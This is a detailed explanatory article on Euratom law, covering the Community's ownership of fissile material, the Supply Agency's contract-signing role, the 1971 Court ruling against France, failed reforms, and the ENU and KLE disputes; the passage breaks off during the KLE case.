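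Ownership was part of the background to the ruling. If someone stole enriched uranium from a Belgian plant, they would be stealing Community property, so the Community had an interest in how states protected it. David Stoddart, a Labour member of the British parliament, later described the ruling as one "concerning the ownership and movement of fissile materials", but in practice it gave the Community a place in the convention. The Court did not order any state to hand over material, and national authorities kept the job of guarding it.

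British ministers were careful to interpret the ruling within those limits. Britain had nuclear weapons and a large civil nuclear industry, and members of parliament wanted to know whether the government had lost control over either. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of parliamentary debates, the Foreign Office minister John Tomlinson answered in December that the ruling concerned a convention on civil material, in an area the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cover, and that Britain's obligations under that treaty were unaffected.

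Frank Hooley, another Labour member, asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, how the ruling would affect Britain's right to make agreements with other countries about buying or reselling fissile material. Benn, who had campaigned against membership of the European Communities in the 1975 referendum, repeated only that the government was studying the ruling. In the same written answers of 17 January, recorded in Hansard (1979), he was firmer about protection, saying the government had "a clear responsibility to protect nuclear materials" in use, in storage or in transit in Britain. He had been advised that the Community must be associated with member states in accepting the convention, but its exact role was still undecided. He added that nobody had suggested changing the safeguards regulation because of the ruling.

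In his answers, Benn discussed guarding and inspecting nuclear material but did not mention who owned it. His government lost office in May. In July, Stoddart asked the new Conservative energy secretary, David Howell, whether he had finished his consultations. Howell replied that the issues were complex and that the government was still considering them (Hansard, 1979).

The convention came into force in 1987, and by 2010 the Community and all its members were parties to it. *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (Grunwald 2010), a survey of Euratom law by a senior Commission lawyer, traces the Community's part in the convention to the treaty's provisions on preventing diversion, without relying on ownership. When the Council approved an amended convention in 2007, it attached a declaration listing the provisions that did not apply to the Community. It would be hard to argue from this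 that ownership was essential to the Community's role, because the treaty's safeguards chapter could justify most of it.

### Brazilian uranium in a German store

Almost thirty years later, private companies brought the ownership question before the Court, and one of them hoped to benefit from the Community's title. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) buys fuel for Brazil's nuclear power stations. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the European enrichment company Urenco delivered enriched uranium to INB in 1984 under a long-standing contract. INB did not need the uranium at once and paid Siemens to store it in Germany, first at Hanau and then at Lingen.

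In 1993 INB made a deal to earn money from this stock. Under the deal, with the Swiss trading company Nuexco Exchange, a buyer would become the owner of the uranium, pay INB for the benefit and return a similar batch later. Nuexco had already given the Swiss bank UBS a potential claim over all its goods. Its American sister company, Nuexco Trading, had meanwhile agreed to supply the Texas Utilities Electric Corporation on similar terms. The American company went bankrupt in 1995, and bankruptcy proceedings against the Swiss one followed a little over a year later. INB, UBS and Texas Utilities all claimed the uranium in the German store.

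INB lost in the regional court at Osnabrück. On appeal it argued that Euratom law had prevented the transfer. Urenco had enriched the uranium inside the Community, and nobody had obtained the approvals that the treaty seemed to require. If the Community had owned the uranium all along, neither Nuexco nor anyone claiming through it could have become the owner, and INB would keep its right to the material. The appeal court at Oldenburg sent the Court of Justice eleven questions.

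The Court gave five answers on 12 September 2006, which Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) prints in full. The most important was that enrichment counts as "processing" under Article 75. Material that a foreign customer sends in for processing and then takes out is exempt from the ownership chapter, so INB's uranium would not have become Community property when Urenco enriched it. INB also did not become a Community undertaking by doing business with European enrichers and storage companies, or by buying and selling enriched uranium stored there. Article 73's requirement of prior Commission consent did not apply to agreements about that uranium if all the parties were foreign.

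Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered* (2006) reports that the Commission had wanted all enrichment contracts to go through the Supply Agency. Grunwald describes a decades-long dispute with France. The Commission and the Agency considered that an enricher working for a foreign customer produced new material in the Community, because most of the added value arose there. France thought the enricher merely processed the customer's uranium, in which case the Agency only had to be notified. The Court agreed with France. The Agency then had to revise its procedures for enrichment contracts, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2006* (2007).

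The judgment shows that the Community does not own material merely because it is located and inspected in the Community. INB's uranium was in Germany for years and subject to safeguards there, but the Community did not own it. A batch of the same enrichment stored beside it would be Community property if a German utility had imported it.

The Court also accepted that a customer need not get back the same uranium it sent. The enricher may return uranium of corresponding quality and quantity, even if nobody can match it to a particular delivery, and may own the raw material in the meantime. This suits an industry in which customers' uranium is interchangeable, but it makes it difficult to think of the Community's title as attached to particular batches. Where plants mix and exchange material, only the accounts can show how much belongs to the Community.

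Six of the eleven questions went unanswered. *Дело C-123/04* (Poiares Maduro, 2006), the opinion of the Court's advocate general, sets out all eleven. The Oldenburg court had asked whether enrichment is "production" under Article 86, and whether contracts are invalid if the parties skip the necessary notices, offers or consents. It had also asked whether anyone can acquire and transfer ordinary ownership under German law in material that Article 86 gives to the Community. Under section 903 of the German Civil Code, an owner may deal with a thing as he likes and exclude others from it. The court asked whether that kind of ownership could exist alongside the Community's, and whether the holder's right of use and consumption was itself a form of property.

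Those questions are central to what the title means. The Court presumably did not answer them because INB's uranium was exempt from the ownership chapter, so the answers would not have affected the case. The magazine reported after the judgment that the result was probably bad news for INB, since the argument from Community ownership was unlikely to persuade the German courts. The Court has still not said exactly what a European utility owns.

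### Empty title, or a power in reserve?

Lawyers on both sides of the argument can draw on Mathijsen's article. He asked what property could mean when others had all its attributes, and this is still the best statement of the sceptical view. But he also identified several consequences of ownership. His idea of an administrative title suggests that the Community holds the material as a public authority, somewhat as a state may own minerals underground while companies extract and sell them.

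The sceptics can point out that little would change without Article 86. Operators would still keep accounts and admit inspectors, the Supply Agency would still conclude contracts, and utilities would still pay for the fuel and burn it. The American government gave up compulsory ownership in 1964 but continued to license and inspect. Since the Community has no financial interest in the fuel, it also lacks an owner's usual reason to watch over it.

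Those who see the Community's title as a reserve of public authority have to show that it could help when the Community's other powers are not enough. The best examples are an unauthorised export and a bankruptcy. In both, the Community would have a claim against third parties who had never agreed to Euratom's rules, because property rights bind more people than a contract does. Article 2(f) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* also supports this reading, since it lists exercising the right of ownership as a Community task separate from preventing diversion.

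In a note published by CVCE, the secretariat of the 1957 negotiations also predicted that a decision for ownership would change how the treaty worked in practice much more than it changed the text. The most obvious evidence of this would be a case in which the Community took material back because it was the owner, but there appears to be none. Nor was material withdrawn under the Community's separate power to impose penalties in any of the eight safeguards cases listed from 1990 to 2006.

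Sellafield, the British reprocessing site, would have been an obvious place to try. Grunwald reports that after persistent breaches of the safeguards rules there, the Commission issued a directive to the British government in 2004. When the government did not comply, the Commission decided to take it to the Court, but had not filed the case by 2010. In February 2006 the Commission formally warned the operator, required it to correct the problems and threatened further legal steps. The operator challenged the warning in April, and the court removed the case from its register in November 2009.

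An owner who distrusted a warehouse's records might collect his goods, but the Commission had good practical reasons not to try that at Sellafield. It had no comparable store, moving plutonium is dangerous, and under Article 89 the operator might have been able to demand the value of whatever it gave up. Most large plants would present the same obstacles, so a threat to reclaim material as its owner is not very convincing against an operator inside the Community. Such a claim is more plausible against a foreign buyer or a creditor, but even there it rests on Mathijsen's reading of the treaty, which no court seems to have tested.

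## How does the Supply Agency buy and sell?

The Supply Agency mostly signs contracts that utilities have already negotiated, rather than buying or selling material itself. A utility chooses its supplier, negotiates the price and pays the bill, but the contract is void without the Agency's signature. The six founding governments had designed the Agency to be more like a trading house, collecting and matching every order and offer in the Community, and most of that design is still in the treaty.

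### The scheme on paper

Articles 52 to 76 are based on equal access to supplies. Article 52 prohibits practices meant to give some users a privileged position. It also forbids the Agency from discriminating between users based on how they intend to use the material, unless that use is unlawful or breaks an outside supplier's conditions.

Under the right of option, a company that produces ores, source materials or special fissile materials in the Community must offer them to the Agency before using, transferring or storing them. A company that both mines and refines can choose at which stage to offer. If the Agency declines, the producer may process the material further but must then offer the result. It may also ask the Commission for permission to sell abroad, on terms no better than those the Agency turned down. The rules are looser for enriched uranium and plutonium, which the producer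 can keep for its own needs or, with the Agency's authorisation, store. This suits a utility that wants to reuse plutonium from its own spent fuel.

The Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. This right even allows it to decide which country imported uranium comes from, as long as the user gets terms at least as good as those the user asked for.

Article 60 describes how the matching should work. Users tell the Agency what they need, including the quantity, origin, delivery dates and price, and producers tell it what they can sell. The Agency circulates the offers along with the total demand, calls for orders by a deadline, and announces the terms on which it can meet them. It has to meet every order unless there is a legal or material obstacle. If there is too little to go round, it normally shares out each offer in proportion to the orders:

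user's share = user's order × (amount on offer / total orders)

Suppose a mine offers 900 tonnes and three utilities order 600, 400 and 200 tonnes, or 1,200 in all. Each gets three-quarters of its order, or 450, 300 and 150 tonnes. In a shortage, a German utility would get the same fraction as a French one, the assurance the Germans had wanted in 1956.

Prices result from this same balancing of supply and demand. If the Agency finds a seller using prices to favour certain users, it reports this to the Commission, which can reset those prices. The Council can also fix prices, but only unanimously and on a proposal from the Commission.

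The drafters also let users bypass the Agency in some cases. Under Article 66, users can ask the Commission to find that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessively high prices. If the Commission agrees, they may buy directly from outside the Community for a year, which the Commission can extend. These are the first two exceptions France had accepted in December 1956. Article 66 omits the third, for supplies on terms different from those of the world market.

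Article 74 lets the Commission exempt small quantities, such as those laboratories use. Article 75 exempts processing contracts, which the parties only have to report to the Agency. The Court confirmed in the Brazilian uranium case that these include enrichment, so one of the most valuable steps in making fuel doesn't need the Agency's signature.

### From matching to signing

The Agency began work on 1 June 1960, under rules it had adopted the month before. Users had to declare their expected needs and producers their available supplies, so that the Agency would know total supply and demand. The rules also allowed procedures to change with supply conditions, which proved more useful. Uranium was plentiful in the 1960s, and utilities had little reason to let the Agency choose their suppliers. France stopped reporting its contracts, arguing that the chapter had lapsed under its revision clause.

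In July 1975 the Agency amended its rules to add a simplified procedure, still used today, in which users and producers negotiate with each other and send the Agency the result. The Euratom Supply Agency's current *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), which replaced the 1960 rules on 1 July 2021, treats direct negotiation as normal and central matching as an emergency measure. It also states that the Agency keeps its exclusive rights under the simplified procedure.

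What the parties have to do depends on the kind of deal.

| Deal | What the parties do | What the Agency does |
|---|---|---|
| A utility buys uranium for up to ten years | Submit the contract within 10 working days of signing | Signs or refuses within 10 working days |
| A utility buys uranium for more than ten years | Submit the contract in the same way | Seeks the Commission's authorisation first |
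| A producer exports material made in the Community | Submit the contract in the same way | Seeks the Commission's authorisation first |
| Conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or storage | Notify the Agency within 10 working days of signing | Acknowledges within 15 working days |
| Small quantities | Report every quarter | Acknowledges, if possible within 15 working days |
| Two traders deal in natural uranium between themselves | Report every month | Uses the information in its market analysis |

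The last row shows a gap in the Agency's exclusive right. A trader can sell natural uranium to another trader without the Agency's signature, because neither will use or process it, but they need the signature if the uranium is enriched.

### One contract from start to finish

Suppose a Swedish utility wants 100 tonnes of natural uranium a year from 2028 to 2033. It can invite tenders from any producers, traders or other utilities, and it chooses a Canadian mining company. EU utilities paid an average of €131.37 a kilogram under long-term contracts in 2025, according to the Euratom Supply Agency. At that price, each year's delivery would cost about €13 million and the whole contract about €79 million.

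The two companies write the contract themselves, but it must name the parties, including the Agency, even though the Agency neither pays for the uranium nor receives any. The contract must also state the quantity or a way to calculate it, the chemical form, the country of origin, the place of delivery, the price or price formula, the duration, and whether the delivery is physical or a book transfer. In a book transfer, a plant that already stores uranium for both companies moves 100 tonnes from one company's account to the other's, and the uranium stays on site.

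Both companies sign and send all the originals to Luxembourg within ten working days, with a form from the Agency's website. The Agency then has another ten working days to decide. If nobody raises a question, the process takes about four weeks. If the Agency asks for more information, its ten days begin only when it has everything it needs, and it may refuse the contract if the companies do not answer within ten working days.

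The Agency usually signs the contract, keeps one original and returns the others with a reference number. It can instead refuse on the ground that the contract might prejudice the aims of the treaty. This ground is broad, but the Agency has to give its reasons in writing, and the parties can take the refusal to the Commission. Article 53 gives the Commission a month to decide, after which the dispute can go to court. The parties can also complain to the Commission if the Agency fails to decide. They need that remedy because silence does not count as approval, and an unsigned contract remains void.

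The Agency may also ask the companies to change some terms before it signs. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Agency had to negotiate over specific conditions more often that year, especially in deals exposed to geopolitical risk.

If the utility later wants 120 tonnes a year, the Agency has to sign the amendment as well. It also has to sign side letters, transfers to another company and agreed terminations. If one party cancels on its own, the parties only have to inform the Agency.

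The utility has now arranged to buy uranium, but it still needs one company to convert the uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, another to enrich it, and a third to make the fuel rods. It notifies the Agency of its contract with each company and receives an acknowledgement. If it had bought uranium that was already enriched, the Agency would have had to sign that contract too. An enricher can't avoid this by including a sale of uranium in a processing contract, because the Agency then treats that contract as a supply contract.

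### A small office with a large title

The Agency has a staff of 17 in Luxembourg, according to the European Union's official profile, *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*. It has financial autonomy, but the Commission supervises it closely. The Commission appoints the Director-General (Michael Hübel since May 2024), can issue directives and veto decisions, and must approve the Agency's rules.

The founders expected the Agency to have its own money. Article 54 provides for a share capital, most of which must belong to the Community and its members, and allows a charge on transactions to cover running costs. In its report on EU agencies for 2024, the European Court of Auditors lists the Agency under the budget heading for European public administration, which mostly pays for the institutions' staff and buildings. That is a reasonable way to fund an office that reviews contracts, but it would not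 buy much uranium. The example above would cost €13 million a year.

An Advisory Committee links the Agency with producers, users and governments. It gives advice but does not decide whether the Agency signs a contract. The committee met twice in 2024 and gave opinions on the accounts, the draft budget, the work programme and the annual report. In June 2026, at its first meeting under a new mandate that runs to 2029, it revived a working group on security of supply and gave a favourable opinion on the draft annual report for 2025, according to the Agency.

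Quarterly figures from the Euratom Supply Agency add up to 266 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2025, or about five a week. The 2024 total was 259, up 17 per cent from the year before. The 2025 total includes 25 spot contracts for natural uranium, which are one-off deals for delivery fairly soon, up from 14 in 2024. Most uranium arrives under long-term contracts that the Agency signed years earlier, so the number of new contracts is a poor guide to the quantity delivered.

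According to the Euratom Supply Agency's rough breakdown, about half of the files it received in 2024 concerned supply under Article 52. The other large group concerned processing contracts under Article 75, and about two in ten files concerned neither, including notifications of small quantities. The categories overlap because one file can include both a supply contract and a processing contract.

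### Has it ever bought anything?

There seems to be no recorded case of the Agency using its right of option, or buying and selling uranium on its own account. Its report for 2024 describes contract work, market analysis, advice to utilities and considerable work on medical isotopes, but no purchases, sales or stocks of its own. The 2021 rules require producers to give the Agency information about their production and stocks when it asks, but do not specify how producers should offer it their output.

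The reason is practical. The option applies only to material produced in the Community, and none of the natural uranium delivered to EU utilities in 2025 came from there. That leaves mainly enriched uranium, which enrichers generally produce to order, and plutonium, which few companies can use. The Agency would also need money to buy these materials. Article 61 lets it ask users for advance payments to help with its long-term commitments to producers, but a utility that can buy directly has no reason to lend the Agency money.

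Highly enriched uranium for research reactors comes closest to an exception. The Community does not produce any, and most of it comes from the United States. In 2014 the Agency signed a memorandum with the American National Nuclear Security Administration on exchanging this material, and renewed it in 2021. Here the Agency negotiates supplies with a foreign government, which is more than it does in an ordinary contract. But it does this to arrange access for the reactors that need the uranium, and there is no sign that it trades on its own account.

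### What the Agency gets from signing

The Agency has unusually detailed knowledge of the market because it reads the contracts, which show prices, quantities, origins and delivery dates, often years before the uranium arrives. Utilities also fill out a questionnaire every January on their stocks and future needs. The Agency can therefore report that EU utilities bought 14,678 tonnes of natural uranium in 2025, 37 per cent of it from Canada, 20 per cent from Kazakhstan and 16 per cent from Russia. At the end of the year they owned 42,522 tonnes in various forms, enough on average for more than three reloads of their reactors. Coverage varied widely between utilities, but each had enough for at least one reload.

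The Agency's rules forbid it to disclose a contract to outsiders without the parties' written permission. It publishes a quarterly spot price only if there are at least three suitable contracts with fixed prices. Utilities signed 25 spot contracts in 2025, but only one quarter had enough suitable contracts for the Agency to publish a price.

However, a government can collect such statistics without a monopoly. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a similar annual report on a market in which utilities buy their own uranium. *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, World Nuclear News' account of both reports, shows that the Administration had to withhold its 2025 figure for Russian uranium to protect individual companies, while the Agency published its figure. That difference is about confidentiality and has little to do with who signs the contracts. The Agency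 also relies on its annual survey for much of what it publishes.

The signature is more valuable because the Agency can stop a purchase just by withholding it, before any uranium changes hands. To enforce a claim of ownership at Sellafield, the Commission would have had to move plutonium out of a working plant. The Agency can also influence deals it eventually approves, since a utility that expects an objection may change its supplier or terms in advance. Outsiders cannot measure that influence, because the figures exclude deals that companies abandon before submitting them.

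The Agency can also suspend the simplified procedure if it establishes that regular supply is in danger. It does this by publishing a decision in the EU's *Official Journal*. Producers may then supply customers outside the Community only after users inside it have what they need. Under the 2021 rules, examples of such a danger are that users cannot get material within a reasonable time, or can get it only at excessively high prices. These are almost word for word the conditions under which Article 66 lets users ask to buy without the Agency. In a serious shortage, the Agency could therefore take control of the market while its largest customers were asking to buy without it, and neither text has a rule for which should prevail.

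The Agency does not appear to have tried this under the 2021 rules, though it has had some reason to. Its quarterly spot price for uranium rose from €64.52 a kilogram at the start of 2021 to €155.20 in the second quarter of 2025, and the war in Ukraine made Russian supplies less certain. But the rules do not define an excessively high price, utilities could still find uranium, and the Agency, with a staff of 17, would have had to start matching their orders itself.

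## Did France's defiance end the purchasing monopoly?

France's defiance did not legally end the monopoly. In December 1971 the Court of Justice held that France had broken the treaty by trading enriched uranium and plutonium without going through the Supply Agency. France had argued that the supply chapter expired at the end of 1964, when the governments missed the deadline for confirming or replacing it. The governments have still done neither, and the Agency keeps its exclusive right because of that ruling.

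### A trial period with no default

The drafters were writing rules for an industry that barely existed, so they ended the supply chapter with Article 76, which provides for revising it. The article's first paragraph lets the Council amend the chapter at any time, by a unanimous vote on a Commission proposal. The second paragraph says the Council may confirm the whole chapter seven years after the treaty came into force. If the Council does not confirm it, new provisions "shall be adopted", again unanimously.

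The article does not specify what happens if the Council does neither. Under the renewal vote that the German cabinet demanded in 1956, the monopoly would have ended unless the Council voted to renew it.

The seven years ran out on 31 December 1964. On 28 November the Commission proposed to drop the right of option, which the Council could restore in a shortage, and to suspend the exclusive right in normal times. At the same Council session the French representative warned that the legal position would become completely uncertain if the Council did not confirm the chapter by the end of the year. The ministers discussed the proposal early in 1965 but did not reach a decision.

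### What France bought and sold

In November 1965 the French government told French companies, public and private, that the chapter no longer applied. It also stopped sending the Commission annual reports on uranium prospecting and stopped proposing members for the Agency's Advisory Committee, according to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (1971). As advocate general, Karl Roemer advised the judges in the case before they ruled.

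The French atomic energy commissariat (CEA), a state body close to the government, then made its own contracts, apparently in 1968. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) lists them.

| Transaction | Material |
|---|---|
| Import from the Kahl centre, West Germany | 3,555 kg of uranium at 1.15% uranium-235 |
| Import from Canada | Plutonium, quantity not given |
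| Import from ENEL, Italy's state electricity company | 116 kg of plutonium |
| Sale to CNEN, Italy's nuclear research body | About 2,000 kg of uranium at 4.7% |
| Processing of uranium from South Africa | Quantity not given |

France had to notify the Agency of the South African deal and let the Agency conclude the other four. Even the uranium from Kahl, only slightly richer in uranium-235 than natural uranium, counted as special fissile material. The Italian plutonium was enough for 14 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. The Commission complained only about who had concluded the contracts and did not allege that anyone had diverted the plutonium.

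The Commission learned of these deals from its safeguards inspectors rather than from the Agency. The inspectors' reports showed material in places where no Agency contract accounted for it. The Community presumably owned the material as well, but the Commission based its case on the supply articles, not on ownership.

France had not abandoned the Agency entirely. Brush, a lawyer at the American Atomic Energy Commission, points out in *Permanence of Powers* (1973) that the CEA kept buying enriched uranium from the United States under an agreement between Washington and Euratom, through contracts the Agency also signed. France therefore still used the Agency to get American fuel, but ignored it when its involvement mainly meant an extra signature.

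In April 1969 the Commission told the CEA that its contracts broke the treaty. The CEA replied that it was following the government's position. The Commission formally warned France in March and October 1970, then took it to court in March 1971. Roemer noted that this was the first dispute over Euratom law between a Community institution and a member state.

### Had the chapter lapsed?

The French government argued that "seven years after" meant by the end of the seventh year, or at most soon afterwards, and more than six further years had passed. In a 1965 case about the common market, the Court had similarly read "when the transitional period has ended" as setting a final date. France also argued that confirming the chapter would be pointless if failing to confirm it had the same effect. In France's view, the old rules had lapsed, the Council had not replaced them, and only the Council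 could do so.

The Commission replied that "after" could hardly mean "before". It argued that the drafters had wanted at least seven years' experience, and that new rules in force on the first day of the eighth year would have cut the trial short. It also argued that the 1965 case did not help France, because that case concerned a deadline for states to meet their obligations, whereas Article 76 gave the date from which the Council could start a procedure.

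Its best argument came from the voting rules. The Council could confirm the chapter by simple majority but needed unanimity to adopt new provisions. If the chapter had lapsed on 1 January 1965, a simple majority could have revived it by "confirming" it later, even though adopting the same rules as new provisions would have required every government's consent. It made more sense to read confirmation as applying to rules still in force, at least provisionally.

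Roemer compared the translations and, according to Brush, found that the German and Dutch versions clearly ruled out a lapse on 1 January 1965, while the French and Italian were less clear. He also thought the drafters could hardly have intended the "temporary disintegration" of the supply system. Brush attributes that phrase to the judges, but it comes from Roemer's opinion.

The judges relied less on the wording and began from the rule that "it cannot be presumed that provisions of the Treaty have lapsed". The member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it. Those powers could return to the states only through an express provision, and Article 76 contained none. Article 76 was meant to let the Council adapt the supply system, so the Council's failure to do so could not abolish that system. Until the Council decided, the chapter stayed in force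 "on a temporary basis".

France objected that this made confirmation pointless, and its objection was stronger than the European Court of Justice allowed. The judges answered that an unconfirmed chapter could be replaced at any moment, while confirmation would make it permanent. But the first paragraph of Article 76 lets the Council amend the chapter at any time and does not exclude a confirmed one, so confirmed and unconfirmed chapters look almost the same in practice. France also correctly predicted that a "temporary" regime without a time limit would not be temporary.

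But if the chapter had lapsed, the result would have been worse. Brush notes that the Agency had concluded many long-term supply contracts, none of which provided for a successor if it ceased to exist. Utilities across the Community would have had contracts with a body that no longer had the power to make them. It seems unlikely that six governments would have arranged this without mentioning it.

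### Disuse and delay

France argued that even if the chapter was still law, nobody applied it. The drafters had expected a shortage of uranium, but there was a glut. For natural uranium, the Agency had stopped matching offers with orders and used an early form of the simplified procedure, under which a contract counted as the Agency's own unless the Agency objected within eight days. According to France, it had never objected. The Agency could not pool orders for enriched uranium either, because the American government had a monopoly over what Europeans could buy and wanted to know the name of each user.

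France complained that the Agency had too much control, but also that it failed to prefer Community producers over foreign ones when prices were equal. France had invested in mines and an enrichment plant to avoid depending on the Americans, while its partners bought wherever it was cheapest. In 1959 the Commission had turned down a French offer of enriched uranium because of the price.

The judges agreed that the structure of the market had kept the Agency's matching from producing a market price for special fissile materials. But its involvement had helped give users in different countries equal access to American fuel under the 1958 agreement. In any case, they added, the supply rules remained binding even when market conditions made them less necessary for a time.

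The second answer is stronger because it does not depend on how useful the Agency had been. A rule for sharing out scarce fuel will be little used when fuel is plentiful, and governments would gain nothing from it if it expired before a shortage came. Letting disuse end the rule would also bypass Article 76, which requires unanimity to change the chapter. A government that could not persuade the other five could stop complying and then cite its own conduct as evidence that the rule had lapsed.

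France's argument about delay had some merit. The Commission had known France's view since 1965, and in April 1967 France refused by letter to send the annual reports. The Commission explained that it had not sued then because the reports mattered little in practice and it still hoped the Council would act. France suspected that the Commission was now seeking from the court what it had failed to get from the Council, and said it should have sued the Council instead.

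The treaty set no time limit for such an action, and the judges held that the Commission could decide when to bring one. A delay in suing could not make a continuing breach lawful. The contracts had come to light mainly through inquiries in 1968, and the Commission had challenged them the following April. A time bar also makes less sense here than in a claim for damages, where a defendant may have lost evidence or spent money assuming nobody would sue. The Commission wanted only a declaration of France's obligations. It remained free to sue the Council as well, but the Council's inaction was no reason to leave existing rules unenforced.

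The judges dealt less convincingly with legal uncertainty. In July 1970 the same Court had refused to condemn France in a different case because a Community institution's failure to act had left France's obligations unclear. France relied on that decision. The judges replied that a state could not excuse a breach by citing uncertainty it could have used the treaty to end, since France could have sued the Council. This answer is reasonable, but they did not explain how it fitted with their decision of the year before.

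France won on one point. The judges dismissed the complaint about annual reports because the CEA published much of the information and the Commission had never specified what was missing. They ruled against France on the contracts, even without proof that any other member had suffered, and ordered it to pay the costs. They did not cancel the contracts or order anyone to return the material.

### Four attempts to rewrite the chapter

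After the judgment, France could no longer plausibly tell its companies that the chapter had expired. Anyone who wanted to end the monopoly had to persuade the Council, which was already considering a second, simpler proposal that the Commission had submitted in 1970. The governments again disagreed over whether to keep the Agency's commercial rights and, if they abolished them, when they could restore them. They broke off the talks in 1973 so that Britain, Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined, could study the subject. The oil crisis and India's nuclear test of 1974 then made the talks harder to resume.

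In June 1979 the Commission gave the Council the choice of confirming, revising or reinterpreting the chapter, and recommended none of the three. The British energy secretary, David Howell, told parliament that month that his government looked forward to discussing a possible revision of the treaty, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 June 1979 vol 968 c303W* (1979). In July France asked for both the option and the exclusive right to be abolished, and for Community producers to be given preference. It had wanted that preference in 1971, but now it was using the procedure the judges had pointed to.

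The fullest attempt was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision adopting new provisions relating to Chapter VI* (1982). The Commission admitted that practices contrary to the exclusive right had kept developing. The Agency had used its option "only implicitly and imperfectly", by taking part in contracts, and many deals through intermediaries escaped it altogether. Eleven years after the judgment, the Commission, which supervised the Agency, described much the same gap between law and practice as France had.

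The Commission proposed to end the monopoly. Companies would make their own contracts and send the Agency a copy within 15 days, and each contract would stand unless the Commission objected within a month. In return, the Commission would gain powers to fine offenders, carry out on-the-spot checks, and require authorisation for all exports, including material imported only for processing. The proposal also needed a new article on treaties with outside suppliers, because the Community's power to make such treaties rested on the monopoly.

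At a hearing in Strasbourg in January 1984, the industry and public bodies almost unanimously opposed the proposed change. *Interim Report* (Ippolito, 1984), written for the European Parliament's energy committee, records that most companies liked the abolition of the monopoly in principle but expected the new controls to create more work. They were used to a monopoly that rarely interfered with them. Felice Ippolito, the committee's rapporteur, thought the old rules gave countries with small nuclear industries some protection in a crisis, at least in theory, and he saw no equivalent guarantee in the new ones. He recommended shelving the proposal.

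There was little pressure to do otherwise, because the Community had enough uranium in stock for about four years and the Court's ruling meant that nothing would lapse if the ministers failed to agree. The ruling may even have made reform harder. If the chapter had expired, all the governments would have had to negotiate a replacement or manage without one. Because it stayed in force, any single government that preferred the old text could keep it by withholding its vote.

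The Court could stop one government from acting as if the monopoly had ended, but it could not give the Agency money to trade with or make ministers agree on the Agency's purpose. Wolf wrote in 2011, in *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*, that the Euratom treaty had never been amended in substance because its members disagree so strongly about nuclear energy. The seven-year clause is still in Title Two of the consolidated text, *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, and the chapter that the judges kept in force "on a temporary basis" has remained in force on that basis for more than sixty years.

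## When has the Agency blocked or changed a deal?

The clearest case dates from January 1994, when the Agency signed a German power company's contract for 400 tonnes of cheap uranium on condition that none of it came from Russia or its neighbours. The company challenged the condition for five years and lost. Over the same years, a Portuguese mining company complained in court that the Agency would not use its powers to find buyers for the company's uranium. It obtained an overdue reply but little else. The judges left the Agency wide freedom to decide when to interfere, and the Agency has used it mainly to limit dependence on Russia, with mixed results.

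### A Portuguese mine without customers

Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU) mined uranium in Portugal, which has no power reactors, so it had to export everything it produced. According to the European Court of Justice's *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), about 73 per cent went to the French utility Électricité de France (EDF) under a long-term contract, and ENU sold the rest on the spot market. EDF then decided not to sign any more long-term contracts. Spot prices at the time did not cover the cost of mining, and ENU's unsold uranium piled up.

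In October 1987, and again a year later, ENU asked the Agency to exercise its right of option over 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The Agency replied that the problem was serious. In December 1989 the Commission agreed that supply policy should include a "special course of action" for such cases. The Agency drew up a plan and tried to persuade utilities to take the Portuguese uranium, but none did.

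A year later ENU formally asked the Commission to make the Agency act, to warn utilities against importing uranium while ENU's remained unsold, and to discuss compensation. The Commission sent an acknowledgement but missed its one-month deadline under Article 53 to rule. ENU sued in April 1991. In February 1993 the judges held that several years of sympathetic letters amounted to an implied refusal, and that the Commission had broken the treaty by not ruling on it. Article 53 covers the Agency's implied acts as well as its express ones, so the Agency can't avoid review by not refusing explicitly.

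But ENU had won only the right to an answer, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 July 1993* (1993) rejected its case on every point. The Commission explained that the Agency exercised its option by signing contracts that users and producers had negotiated. Users could negotiate with any producer inside or outside the Community, and no rule gave Community uranium preference. The Commission found that ENU's prices were too high, and that the "special course of action" could only mean serious efforts at persuasion, which the Agency had been making since 1987. ENU also sued for damages. The Court of First Instance, the lower of the two Community courts, ruled against it in September 1995, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in March 1997.

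On the Commission's account, the option does little, because the Agency exercises it by signing other people's contracts. That cannot help a producer who has no contract and so most needs a public buyer. But a duty to buy would have made the Agency subsidise the most expensive mines, and it had no money to do so. France had complained in the 1971 case that the Agency did not favour Community producers, and ENU's defeat confirmed that it did not have to. By 1998, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 1998* (2022), mines in the EU were producing only 800 tonnes a year, and those in Spain and France were expected to close.

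### Cheap uranium for a German reactor

In November 1993 Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which ran a nuclear power station in Germany, sent the Agency a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL). The price was low and the contract named no country of origin, so the Agency asked where the uranium came from. BNFL answered that it came from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia. On 29 December KLE complained to the Commission that the Agency had missed its deadline of ten working days. On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract, but added a condition that the uranium must not originate in a CIS country, "either directly or indirectly".

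KLE could still buy from BNFL, though presumably not at that price. It asked the Commission to order the Agency to sign the contract without conditions, or else to make Euratom pay the extra cost of replacement uranium. The Commission refused both requests in the *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994). It held that the ten days had started only when the Agency knew the uranium's origin, and it rejected KLE's other arguments.

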